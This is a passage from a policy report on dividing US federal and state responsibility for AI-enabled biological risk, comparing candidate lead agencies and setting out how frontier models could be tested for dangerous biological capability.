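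A single national regulator would answer to all voters, but its mistakes would affect the whole country. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that it could become a bottleneck, as critics say of the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It could also be too lenient. Weinberg prefers several regulators working in parallel because "independent bodies produce independent ideas". If each regulator has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, two independent regulators have a 1% chance of both missing it. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless model, and either can stop a release, the harmless model has a 19% chance of being blocked. The extra protection also disappears if both regulators rely on the same flawed test, which is quite likely when so few people can design these tests.

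### What Congress did with earlier technologies

In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) thinks nobody can draw the right boundary in advance. He would have Congress and the states divide responsibility for AI issue by issue over several years, with Congress displacing narrow kinds of state law once it knows what those laws do. He agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. He bases his case for going slowly mostly on history.

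Americans began to use electricity at home in the 1880s. It had to come from a generator within a few miles, and cities regulated it. From 1907 the states took over as the main regulators, and new technology carried power over longer distances. Courts then struck down state rules on sales across state lines. In 1935 Congress gave the federal government control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales and in-state transmission to the states. States still license electricians and decide how deep companies must bury power lines.

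Ball and Rozenshtein argue for federal control by pointing out that electrical outlets don't differ from state to state. They are right that outlets are more useful when they are the same everywhere, but states can license electricians differently without making appliances unusable. A standard test for dangerous biological ability is more like the outlet, while inspecting a laboratory is more like licensing an electrician.

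Congress also divided authority over aviation in stages. In 1958, after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules, it created a federal agency with exclusive control of the airspace. In 1978 it barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, and cut back its own rules on them. States kept their laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage. Responsibility for airport noise was harder to assign, because an airport disturbs its neighbours but serves the whole country. Courts, legislators and federal agencies worked out an answer over decades. Bullock argues that they could not have found one a few years after the invention of the aeroplane, when modern airports did not exist.

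Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress rarely takes over a whole policy area and that when it displaces state laws, it typically puts a federal rule in their place. It has most often acted after state laws have begun to conflict but before they are entrenched. California became the first state to limit car emissions in the early 1960s, but manufacturers asked for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' emissions rules but let California seek a waiver. Congress can also act quickly. President Obama signed a much weaker federal law on labelling genetically modified food less than a month after the Vermont law it replaced took effect.

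In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no serious conflict between state laws on model development. Several states have passed laws for frontier developers since then, so by their reasoning the right time for Congress to act is probably closer. They already thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for model development and for extreme risks such as chemical and biological weapons. Few state AI laws deal with either. They cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024, many of them about sexual imagery, political advertising or new advisory bodies. Congress could take over the regulation of biological risk and leave nearly all of these laws in place.

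Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that Congress made mistakes in this history. The bigger difficulty for biology is that Congress learned from accidents. It could reform air traffic control after a crash, but the first AI-assisted epidemic might kill far more people than any crash, and nobody should plan to learn from it. Bullock's approach partly answers this, because it lets states keep protecting people while Congress decides. That works for duties on developers, where one large state can influence the whole industry, but not for DNA orders, where a buyer can go elsewhere.

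Bullock includes nuclear power among his examples of gradual division. It was gradual, but it began with complete federal control, which Congress then relaxed.

### Nuclear power: safety for Washington, economics for the states

The federal government kept a monopoly on nuclear reactors until 1954, when Congress let private companies build and run them under federal licence. In 1959 Congress allowed the federal regulator to give states control of some nuclear materials, but never enough fissile material for a critical mass. The states had to run programmes compatible with the federal one. A similar arrangement could work for laboratories, with federal inspectors responsible for the most dangerous organisms and states for the rest.

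The leading case on the boundary between federal and state power is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). In 1976 California had banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two power companies argued that only the federal government could impose such a ban.

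The justices agreed that the federal government had complete control of nuclear safety, so a state could not ban reactors because it feared radiation. But Congress had left states to decide whether they needed more power, what kind of plant should supply it, where to build the plant and what customers should pay. California said its reasons were economic, because reactors that ran out of room for spent fuel might have to shut down, which made nuclear power an unpredictable investment. The Court accepted this and upheld the ban.

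The justices refused to look for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons and a state could still stop new plants by refusing individual permits on economic grounds. They said Congress could change the law if states misused that power. Two justices agreed with the result but objected to the suggestion that a state may not ban nuclear plants for safety reasons.

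The decision gave state legislators an obvious reason to justify their laws on economic grounds. In *Holtec International v. The State of New York*, federal judge Karas (2025) describes how New York responded to a company's plan to release treated radioactive water from the closed Indian Point plant into the Hudson River. In February 2023 a state senator introduced a bill to stop such releases, citing risks to health and property values. In May he introduced another, with a supporting memo that mentioned only economic harm, and the governor signed it. Karas ruled that federal law still displaced it. According to Stempel, reporting for Reuters, he reasoned that the state law significantly constrained the company's decisions about how to dispose of radioactive material safely. The appeal is not over, but Mehta (2026), in *2nd Circ. Doubts NY's Power To Regulate Nuclear Discharge*, reports that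 the judges seemed sceptical of New York's law at a hearing in October.

Massachusetts has so far succeeded with a broader law. Connecticut Public's *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water* (2026) reports that the state refused in September to let Holtec release up to 1.1 million gallons from another closed plant into Cape Cod Bay. The state relied on a ban on dumping industrial waste in protected waters. Its environment commissioner drew on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that let Virginia ban uranium mining. Holtec says federal law overrides the state's decision, and it could go to court. Meanwhile the water is evaporating, and people on both sides have suggested that this could be more hazardous than releasing it into the bay.

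More than forty years after *Pacific Gas*, companies and states still argue over the line between safety and economic regulation. Congress would invite the same argument if it reserved "AI safety" for itself and left "consumer protection" to the states. It would do better to divide specific activities, such as testing a model or inspecting a laboratory, between the federal government and the states. Courts would still have to decide hard cases about a state law's effects, but they would have less reason to search a senator's memos for the law's purpose.

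The comparison with nuclear reactors is limited. A state that refuses a reactor avoids much of the danger, because a reactor stays where it is built. States could also use their power over the land and electricity that data centres need to obstruct the training of AI models, but a state that refused a data centre would remain just as exposed to a model trained elsewhere.

### The European Union: models at the centre, police and hospitals at home

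The European Union divides responsibility for regulating AI mainly by what is being regulated. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, explains that member countries enforce most of the rules on AI systems, such as software used for high-risk purposes. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on the general-purpose models underlying such systems, including requirements to evaluate the most capable models and assess their risks.

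The EU AI Act's *Article 88* gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the companies that provide these models. *Recital 162*, part of the law's statement of reasons, justifies this by the expertise available at EU level. The Commission's AI Office exercises these powers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. Until August 2026 the office could only engage informally with developers. It has been able to compel them since then, but four months is too short to judge the results.

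The EU left its members to enforce the rules on AI systems and gave them until August 2025 to name the authorities responsible. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 countries. This doesn't prove that the other 19 had done nothing, but it supports the concern about uneven enforcement raised by researchers Marcelin cites. A central regulator for models at least avoids waiting for 27 governments to find specialists.

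The boundary between a model and a system is also awkward, since a company such as OpenAI makes both the model and the chatbot. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, which would put one regulator in charge of both.

Most other tasks stay with the member countries. Under the EU treaties, they organise their own health services and are solely responsible for national security. They also keep control over most criminal law, although the EU can set minimum rules for some serious cross-border crimes. If an AI model's user in France ordered DNA from a German supplier and people in Italy fell ill, the AI Office could demand documents from the model's developer, but French police would have to find the user and Italian hospitals would have to treat the patients.

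In the European Union, the Commission is building up the technical expertise, while national governments hold the intelligence about who might want a biological weapon. The AI Office could therefore know exactly what a model can do without knowing that a group in one member country is trying to exploit it. The US federal government has both the expertise and the intelligence, so it has less excuse for that gap, although its agencies still have to share what they know.

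### What the states would keep

In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) proposes that Congress set a national minimum that states can build on, "a scaffold, not a ceiling". His main model is the Clean Air Act, under which a federal agency sets standards and each state plans how to meet them. He also suggests waivers that let states test new safeguards, and federal money for states that adopt model laws. He accepts that a few national interests, such as cross-border data security, may need uniform standards.

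Hung argues that states should have room to act because AI's harms are often local. People in Boston and Phoenix may reasonably want different rules on facial recognition, but they have no similar reason to want different protection from a pathogen, so the argument is weak for the safety of the model itself. The Clean Air Act is a better precedent for biology than his own example suggests, because air pollution also crosses state lines and Congress still gave the states a large role. Waivers would have to be limited to stricter rules, however, because a state that loosened its rules on DNA suppliers would put people in other states at risk.

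At the panel Keith describes, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a simpler division in which the federal government would deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states would keep matters such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. This fits the spillover test well, and it matters that the proposal comes from a state legislator who opposes broad federal preemption. Weinberg, who is outside government, proposes a similar division but would let states go further than the federal minimum even on catastrophic risks.

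Nobody can know in advance how much harm an act of biological misuse will cause. The same chatbot conversation or parcel of DNA could lead to nothing, to one poisoning or to an epidemic. Prosecutors can wait to see how large the harm was before deciding who takes the case, but a rule meant to prevent harm has to apply before its size is known.

Fiefia's own bill also shows how hard it is to keep state and federal responsibilities separate while Congress does nothing. Under the bill, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public, report incidents and shield whistleblowers. Any federal law on catastrophic risk would probably include the same duties. Fu and Phillips-Robins consider this a legitimate use of state power because a state can show that an approach works or push Congress to act. A state law can be useful for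 a few years even if the federal government should eventually take over the task.

The table applies the tests to the main tasks in the United States. The last column is a judgement, and its entries on developers and laboratories are the most open to dispute.

| Task | Spillovers | Secrets, expertise and scale | Speed and experiment | Accountability and the lone regulator | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
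| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Nearly all the benefit goes to other states | Needs classified knowledge and scarce specialists; wasteful to repeat | States can demand tests but would struggle to run them | One bad test misleads everyone | National, with an independent second check |
| Safety duties for frontier developers | Benefits and costs both leave the state | Few companies, but duties could conflict | States have acted first and can compare reporting rules | Outsiders can't vote on a state's rule; a lax national agency exposes everyone | National minimum, with state laws at least until it exists |
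| Screening DNA orders | Buyers can go to the least careful supplier | One shared system costs less than fifty | A looser state rule opens a gap for everyone | One flawed list fails everywhere | National |
| Licensing and inspecting laboratories | Work is local, but an escape may not be | Dangerous organisms need specialists; inspectors need local knowledge | States can start now and vary their methods | Two sets of inspectors may catch more, but each may blame the other | National standards, state inspection of lower-risk work |
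| Investigation and prosecution | Suspects and evidence cross state lines | Intelligence is federal; local police know the area | Local police usually arrive first | An unclear lead causes delay | Federal for cross-border cases, state for local ones |
| Detecting and treating an outbreak | A late warning harms the neighbours | Stockpiles and advanced laboratories suit the nation; hospitals are local | Local staff see the first patients | Several warning systems can catch what one misses | State care, national data and supplies |
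| Compensating victims | Most victims may live elsewhere | A national fund spreads the loss more widely | State courts already hear injury claims | One underfunded scheme fails every victim | Shared |

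## Choosing a lead federal agency

Several of these tasks belong at the national level, but the United States has no single biosecurity agency to take them on. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership*, a Texas A&M University paper by Snyder, Epstein and colleagues (2025), counts more than a dozen agencies and offices with a share of the work. Each can act only in certain circumstances, for example when a laboratory holds a listed pathogen or takes a federal grant.

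Congress has to decide both which activities federal rules should cover and which agency should enforce them. A new agency that took over only existing federal powers would have the same gaps in authority.

### What federal agencies can already do

| Power | Who runs it | When it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Select Agent Program | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department | Someone holds an agent or toxin on a list (63 as of January 2025) | Dangerous organisms that are not on the list |
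| NIH Guidelines on genetic engineering | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The institution takes federal money | Institutions that take none |
| Import permits | CDC and the Agriculture Department | Someone brings a pathogen into the country | Work with material that is already there |
| Export controls | Commerce and State Departments | A controlled item or technology goes to a foreign recipient | Risks that don't come from a controllable item |
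| Criminal law on weapons of mass destruction | FBI | Investigators suspect a crime | Work that is careless but not criminal |
| July 2026 policy on high-risk research | Agencies that fund life-science research | A researcher or institution takes federal life-science money | Institutions that take none, and most purely computational work |

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, describes a "streetlight effect" in which each agency looks for danger where its own tools work. A scientist who isn't using a listed agent may conclude that the project raises no security concerns.

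Snyder and colleagues cite an estimate that private organisations do 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States, and that about a quarter of this private work, or 6% of the total, has no federal oversight. No federal authority could stop a well-meaning but reckless researcher in a privately funded laboratory from trying to make an unlisted virus spread more easily. The share without oversight is small, but someone who wanted to avoid attention would have good reason to work in it.

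An incident in Reedley, California, shows the gaps in practice. In December 2022 a city code enforcement officer followed up a complaint about cars parked at a supposedly empty warehouse. Inside she found nearly a thousand mice and samples of some twenty infectious agents. They belonged to a business that seems mainly to have packed fraudulent medical test kits. Fourteen local, state and federal agencies became involved, and officials reported confusion about who was responsible for what. The FBI found no evidence of terrorism and handed the case back to local officials. A CDC team concluded from the labels on the samples, without testing any, that no listed agents were present. The CDC then decided it had no authority to help with testing or with cleaning up the site.

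Snyder and colleagues think a dedicated agency would probably have coordinated the response better. That is plausible, but better coordination wouldn't have been enough. The CDC believed its authority ended with the list, and a new agency with the same list would have had the same problem.

### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

In July 2026 the White House moved away from lists. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, defined as work that is likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and that could seriously harm society. The definition depends on what the experiment might produce, so in principle it covers an AI-designed organism that no list could name in advance.

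Research that might meet the definition needs a review before a federal agency can fund it. The scientist and an institutional committee assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to recommend whether the agency should fund the work. The body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers say their projects don't meet the definition. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

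Under the policy, an institution that takes any federal life-science money must check all its life-science research, including privately funded projects, and report the risky ones every year. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions that take no federal money to do the same. Ignoring this could count against them if they later apply for federal funding. According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all such research would require a new statute.

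Purely computational research, including the use of a model to design a new biological agent, is exempt from the ban unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. If a grant proposal includes plans to make the designed agent, the ordinary definitions apply. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) will convene agencies to monitor AI in biology. The administration chose monitoring over a ban on funding, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out.

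This exemption is reasonable, since a design harms nobody until someone makes it. But it leaves a gap when different institutions design and make the agent. A university could use federal money to design a dangerous agent, and a company with no federal funding could make it. The policy would not prohibit either step unless someone of concern took part.

The broad definition has also drawn criticism. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that vague wording will leave them less sure of what the government will fund. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), experts warn that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Giving up the list makes the rules more adaptable, but reviewers have to judge each case,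 so much depends on their skill and independence. The funding agencies set up the review body and decide on its recommendations.

### The candidates

The table compares the possible leads. Several entries, especially those on expertise and conflicts, are matters of judgement.

| Candidate | Legal power now | Expertise | Classified information | Conflicts of mission | What a new administration could change |
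|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, including CAISI | Strong on exports; no general power over AI developers | AI testing and technical standards; less on pathogens | Available to cleared staff, but other agencies collect most of it | Promotes American industry | CAISI's name, priorities and staffing |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Binding rules for listed agents; conditions on research grants | Strongest on pathogens and public health; weaker on frontier AI | Available to some staff, but most of its work is open | Funds and carries out research that it also oversees | Grant conditions quickly; select-agent rules more slowly |
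| Homeland Security | No general power over laboratories or models | Terrorism, infrastructure and emergencies | Good access through its own intelligence office | May treat ordinary research as a threat | Its priorities among many security tasks |
| Energy and its laboratories | Controls its own laboratories, not other people's | Supercomputing, weapons science and some biology | Good access, since some laboratories do secret weapons work | Promotes AI for scientific research | Research programmes and budgets |
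| White House coordination | Can direct agencies but needs a statute to bind private laboratories | Few specialists of its own | The widest access | Weighs safety against economic and political aims | Almost everything, at once |
| New independent authority | Whatever Congress grants | Would take over or recruit staff | Congress would have to arrange it | Fewest, if it funds no risky research | Hard to abolish, but its leadership may be exposed |

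HHS has the strongest claim to lead, based on existing law and its knowledge of pathogens. Its main weakness is that it includes NIH, the country's largest funder of biomedical research. From 2017, an HHS committee reviewed the riskiest pathogen research before the department funded it, but only four projects had reached the committee by 2024. Yet in a survey that Snyder and colleagues cite, 53 of 368 biosafety and biosecurity professionals at federally funded institutions (14%) said their workplace did research that might belong in that category. The survey probably overstates how common such research was, because some respondents shared an employer and others may have misunderstood the definition. Even so, Snyder and colleagues think it strongly implies that there was more of this work than the committee saw.

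White House coordination is the quickest to set up and the least durable. The White House published an oversight policy for risky research in May 2024. A year later, President Trump ordered it revised or replaced, and the current policy replaced it in July 2026. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up the review committees the new policy requires. A later president could replace this policy just as easily, whereas repealing a statute would take an act of Congress.

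CAISI is similarly exposed to changes of administration. It was still called the AI Safety Institute when Snyder and colleagues listed it in January 2025, and the new administration renamed it within months. It is also small for a potential national lead. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks Congress in *Risky Business* to give CAISI at least $8 million a year for standards and safeguards in AI-enabled biology. That might pay for a good testing team, but not for inspecting the country's laboratories as well.

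The Energy and Homeland Security Departments would be more useful as partners than as the lead. The Energy Department's laboratories can test a dangerous capability in secret, which most university groups cannot. But the department also runs the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI, so it would have a conflict of interest as the lead. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Homeland Security would bring intelligence and emergency planning, but it would have to build laboratory regulation almost from nothing.

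### Proposals for a single authority

Snyder and colleagues want a new agency, separate from any department that funds or carries out life-science research. It would oversee what they call "bioresponsibility", a commitment to doing such research ethically, safely and securely. The agency would take over the Federal Select Agent Program and pathogen import permits, register high-risk laboratories and regulate suppliers of synthetic DNA. Its rules would apply to everyone in the country regardless of who pays for the research, which would close the gap in oversight of private laboratories.

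The proposal would also change how the government enforces the rules. The agency would treat most violations as problems to fix, and save penalties for people who were reckless, refused to cooperate or kept offending. A semi-independent board would collect reports of accidents and near misses, which in most cases could not be used to punish the person reporting. The board is modeled on aviation, where similar reporting helped reduce errors. This approach suits accidents better than attacks, because a person planning an attack will not report himself, although a colleague might.

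The head of the agency would report to the president, who could dismiss them only for cause, though Congress can't rely on that protection. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful regulator in this way. A president might therefore be able to replace the agency's head at will, but the agency would still have its own budget and statute.

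Snyder and colleagues found that some biosafety professionals were enthusiastic about reorganisation, while some life scientists feared that any reorganisation would slow research. One high-security research institution told them that compliance under the present system already took more than $1 million and a thousand hours of staff time a year. They point out that Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have more unified rules than the United States and publish more life-science papers per person. Many things affect how much scientists publish, so this shows only that unified rules are compatible with productive research. None of the three countries relies on a single regulator. Canada splits responsibility for human and animal pathogens, Switzerland divides the work between two offices, and the United Kingdom has a counter-terrorism office handle security for the most dangerous agents.

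The Federation of American Scientists cares more about what the agency can do than where it sits in government. Its seven requirements include identifying a danger before choosing the tool to deal with it, covering private research and AI-enabled design, testing new rules on a small scale, and revising them regularly. In its view, officials who spot a new problem today have no single agency they can order to solve it. It estimates that such an agency could have introduced DNA screening in 18 months, whereas basic oversight has taken two decades. That estimate is a guess, since no such agency has ever existed, and Congress would still have had to agree on a screening law.

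The Federation also supports a review that Congress could order first. Section 6 of the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would have the White House identify gaps in biosafety and biosecurity oversight, look for powers to consolidate and write a plan for carrying out the changes. The review might lead to a new agency, but the bill would not create one. According to the Congressional Research Service, another bill, S. 4363, would have the next federal assessment of biological threats cover how to modernise the relevant powers. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes them.

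A review would cost little and could identify which powers overlap before Congress starts moving staff. But the Federation itself says that decades of reports have recommended reform, so another will help only if Congress sets a deadline for acting on the plan.

### One regulator or several

*Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood Randall's August 2026 plan from Harvard's Belfer Center, would keep several agencies in charge. A body such as CAISI would set standards for testing advanced models, and a new federal office would oversee sensitive biological data. An HHS team would coordinate biosecurity across the government, while Homeland Security, Defense and HHS would together lead on protecting the biotechnology industry as critical infrastructure. Sherwood Randall also calls for a single statute on high-risk biological research and for safety rules that apply to every laboratory, so Congress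 could unify the law while leaving responsibility divided among agencies.

Other plans divide the work among departments. One, republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), would put a biosafety and biosecurity office in Commerce and a biological threat unit under the Director of National Intelligence, and have the CDC combine outbreak data. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also calls for different strategies for different sectors instead of a single biosecurity strategy. That is reasonable, although a single agency could run more than one strategy.

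The best reason to have several agencies is specialisation. Testing a language model and inspecting a laboratory take different skills, and people who are good at one may be poor at the other. Several agencies are also harder to capture, because if the regulated companies or researchers come to dominate one, another may still object. With a single regulator, capture or a budget cut could weaken every safeguard at once.

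Several agencies can protect the country only if somebody is responsible for the work that none of them covers alone. Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives much more help with a certain kind of laboratory work. The developer may need stronger safeguards, DNA suppliers may need to check certain orders more closely, and inspectors may need to visit different laboratories. If each agency waits for another to take the lead, nobody may act on the finding, even though every agency has done its own job properly. Agencies can also fight over the same task. Snyder and colleagues report that several already inspect the same laboratories and sometimes repeat each other's checks, although each inspection can interrupt research.

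A single authority would reduce these failures but not eliminate them. Under the Texas A&M plan, suspicious DNA orders would still go to law enforcement, and the State Department would still lead diplomacy. The regulatory powers it lists cover laboratories, DNA suppliers and imports, but not AI developers, so the new authority would depend on CAISI or another body for warnings about models.

The evidence for having fewer regulators is therefore clearer than the evidence for having only one. The best arrangement is probably a single regulator for laboratories and biological materials, independent of NIH, and a separate body for AI models. Snyder and colleagues accept that a regulator inside a department can work if it has enough independence, and cite the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration as examples. Placing the regulator inside a department would be less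 disruptive than building a new agency, but would give the department head more influence over it.

Congress would also have to name someone to settle disputes between the two bodies. A White House official could see the relevant intelligence and call both agencies together, but the more independent Congress makes a regulator, the less power that official has to order it to act. A statute could partly address this by requiring CAISI to report serious findings to the laboratory regulator within days, and the regulator to respond by a fixed date. The agencies would then have a legal duty to act on a warning even if the White House post were empty or the next president had little interest in biosecurity.

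## Testing AI models for dangerous biological capability

No agency can respond to a dangerous AI model until somebody has tested it. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and no federal law requires them to allow outside testing. The federal government relies on voluntary agreements. Illinois, however, has passed a law that requires outside audits, and some members of Congress want a national scheme.

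Testing requires somebody to choose which models to test, get access to them, run the tests and decide what result counts as dangerous. Somebody also has to check the safeguards, decide who sees the findings and test again when a model changes. The table compares six possible testers, and several of its entries are matters of judgement.

| Tester | Access to the model | Classified threat information | Main weakness |
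|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, from the start of training | Only what the government shares | Loses money if a bad result delays a release |
| Independent verification organization | Whatever the law or its contract provides | Usually none | The developer pays it |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Almost as good as the developer's | Only if they have security clearances | May grow too close to the company |
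| CAISI with the national laboratories | By agreement with each developer | The best of the six | Small budget; exposed to political pressure |
| A state agency | Whatever state law requires | Little or none | Few specialists |
| A foreign institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute | By agreement with each developer | Its own country's, plus what allies share | Can't stop a release in the United States |

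An independent verification organization is a private auditor that the government licenses to assess a frontier developer's safety measures. Embedded evaluators do similar work from inside the company, where they can follow a model as it develops.

### Which models to test

Most laws for frontier developers determine which models they cover by training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would do the same, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Such a rule is attractive because a developer can estimate the number before training begins, and a regulator can check it without knowing any biology.

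Developers rarely publish how much computation they use to train a model, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. That is five times the threshold, so Grok 4 would count as a frontier model.

Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA sequences, would not. Hindustan Times reports that the researchers who made the AI-designed bacteriophages used Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each unit of data:

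6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 2% of the threshold, so the bill would exempt Evo 2 from tests of whether it is dangerous. The computation used to train a language model is a reasonable guide to its general ability, but a fairly small biological model can do specialised design work if it is trained on good enough data. Cheaper language models can matter too, since OpenAI gave even the cheapest GPT-5.6 model its High rating for biology.

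Congress could set a lower threshold for biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 took more than 20 times that many to train. But Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion letters of DNA, which works out at roughly 10²² operations, below even the lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computation threshold by rule, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it.

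It would be better to select biological design tools for testing by their capabilities and training data. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools, which suggests that experts can sort tools this way. A national body could test the few that look most dangerous without testing the other thousand or so. The government would probably have to pay for the tests, because most university groups couldn't.

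AI tools that design biological sequences also need different tests from chatbots. An expert can grade a chatbot's answer by reading it, but evaluating a new sequence may require making the molecule first.

### Getting access before release

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's testing as focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so biology is part of it. (By October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

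In June, President Trump created another way for the government to get early access to models. His executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about cybersecurity and does not mention biology. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

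A model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would therefore fall outside the order. That may be rare, since the most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at both. Even for covered models, though, the order doesn't assign anyone to test biological capabilities, so CAISI's own agreements are still the main route for such testing. Both arrangements depend on developers' cooperation. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* points out that companies can choose when and how to take part in the reviews, though one that refused might face criticism if its model later caused harm.

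The White House finished its framework for the reviews in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the framework adds biology to what the order covers.

Thirty days is enough time to run sets of questions and look for weak safeguards, but not to run a laboratory trial like Active Site's. Evaluators embedded in the company could start while the model was still in training, and could see how employees were using it before its release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and limits how long each inspector stays at one plant so that they don't become too close to the operator. AI evaluators would need the same limit, and the company should not be able to dismiss them for an unwelcome result.

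The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to let verification organizations see unredacted records and assessments at any time. A foreign institute has no such right against an American company. Britain's institute, for example, can test a model early only if the developer agrees.

### Secret tests and public ones

The case for national governments doing the testing is strongest for designing the tests and marking the answers. The most useful questions are about the steps at which past attempts to make weapons failed, and intelligence agencies know more about those failures than anyone else. A list of such questions would help an attacker, so the tester has to keep it secret. A university biologist may not be able to tell whether a model's unusual explanation for a failed experiment is a discovery or a mistake, but a specialist at a national laboratory might.

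The June order set up this kind of secret testing for hacking ability and allows agencies to share the results with developers. Congress could require the same for biology, but the NSA would be the wrong agency to lead this testing because most of the relevant specialists work in the Energy Department's laboratories and the health agencies.

Much of the testing doesn't need secret information. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has 600 questions on chemistry that can be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best models answered about 67% correctly. DualChem doesn't test biology, but a tester could build a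 biological version in the same way.

Scale kept the questions private because models learn from widely distributed tests, and their scores then rise without a matching rise in ability. Even a private test becomes saturated once every new model scores close to 100%, and it can then no longer show which model is more capable. A test can lose its value as a comparison with human experts before that. Models already outscore leading experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so an official would learn little from a few more points about whether the threat had grown. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, reviews the gap between test scores and actual danger.

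Testers can replace questions that are no longer useful and check high scores against trials with people. But when questions are kept secret, outside scientists can't check them for errors, so a bad test is harder to spot. This is a good reason to have a second tester, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, write its own questions.

### Deciding what result is too dangerous

A test score means little unless someone has decided beforehand what the developer must do in response. OpenAI, for example, had no threshold for GPT-6.2's simulated laboratory project. A company that sets the threshold after seeing the result can always choose one that lets it go ahead.

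The FRONTIER Act would have verification organizations judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Trahan's summary defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard is too weak for models with very large benefits. Suppose a model brings the country $50 billion a year in benefits and creates a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. A new $100 million safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth 50 times its cost, but the model would pass without it.

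A better standard would also require any further safeguard that was clearly worth its cost. The bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, so the official might be able to add this requirement by rule.

How much risk the public should accept is a political decision as much as a scientific one. A government accountable to voters should make it, with advice from testers. Private auditors should not set the limit because they compete for clients, and the auditor that tolerates the most risk could win the most business. States could set stricter thresholds, but if a biological test is secret, they would have to rely on the score the federal government reports.

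### Checking the safeguards

A model can have a dangerous ability and still be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards work. Testers therefore need to examine a version without safeguards, to find out what the model can do, and then the version customers will use. A good result on the customer version doesn't help much if the developer plans to publish the model's parameters, because other people can then remove the safeguards.

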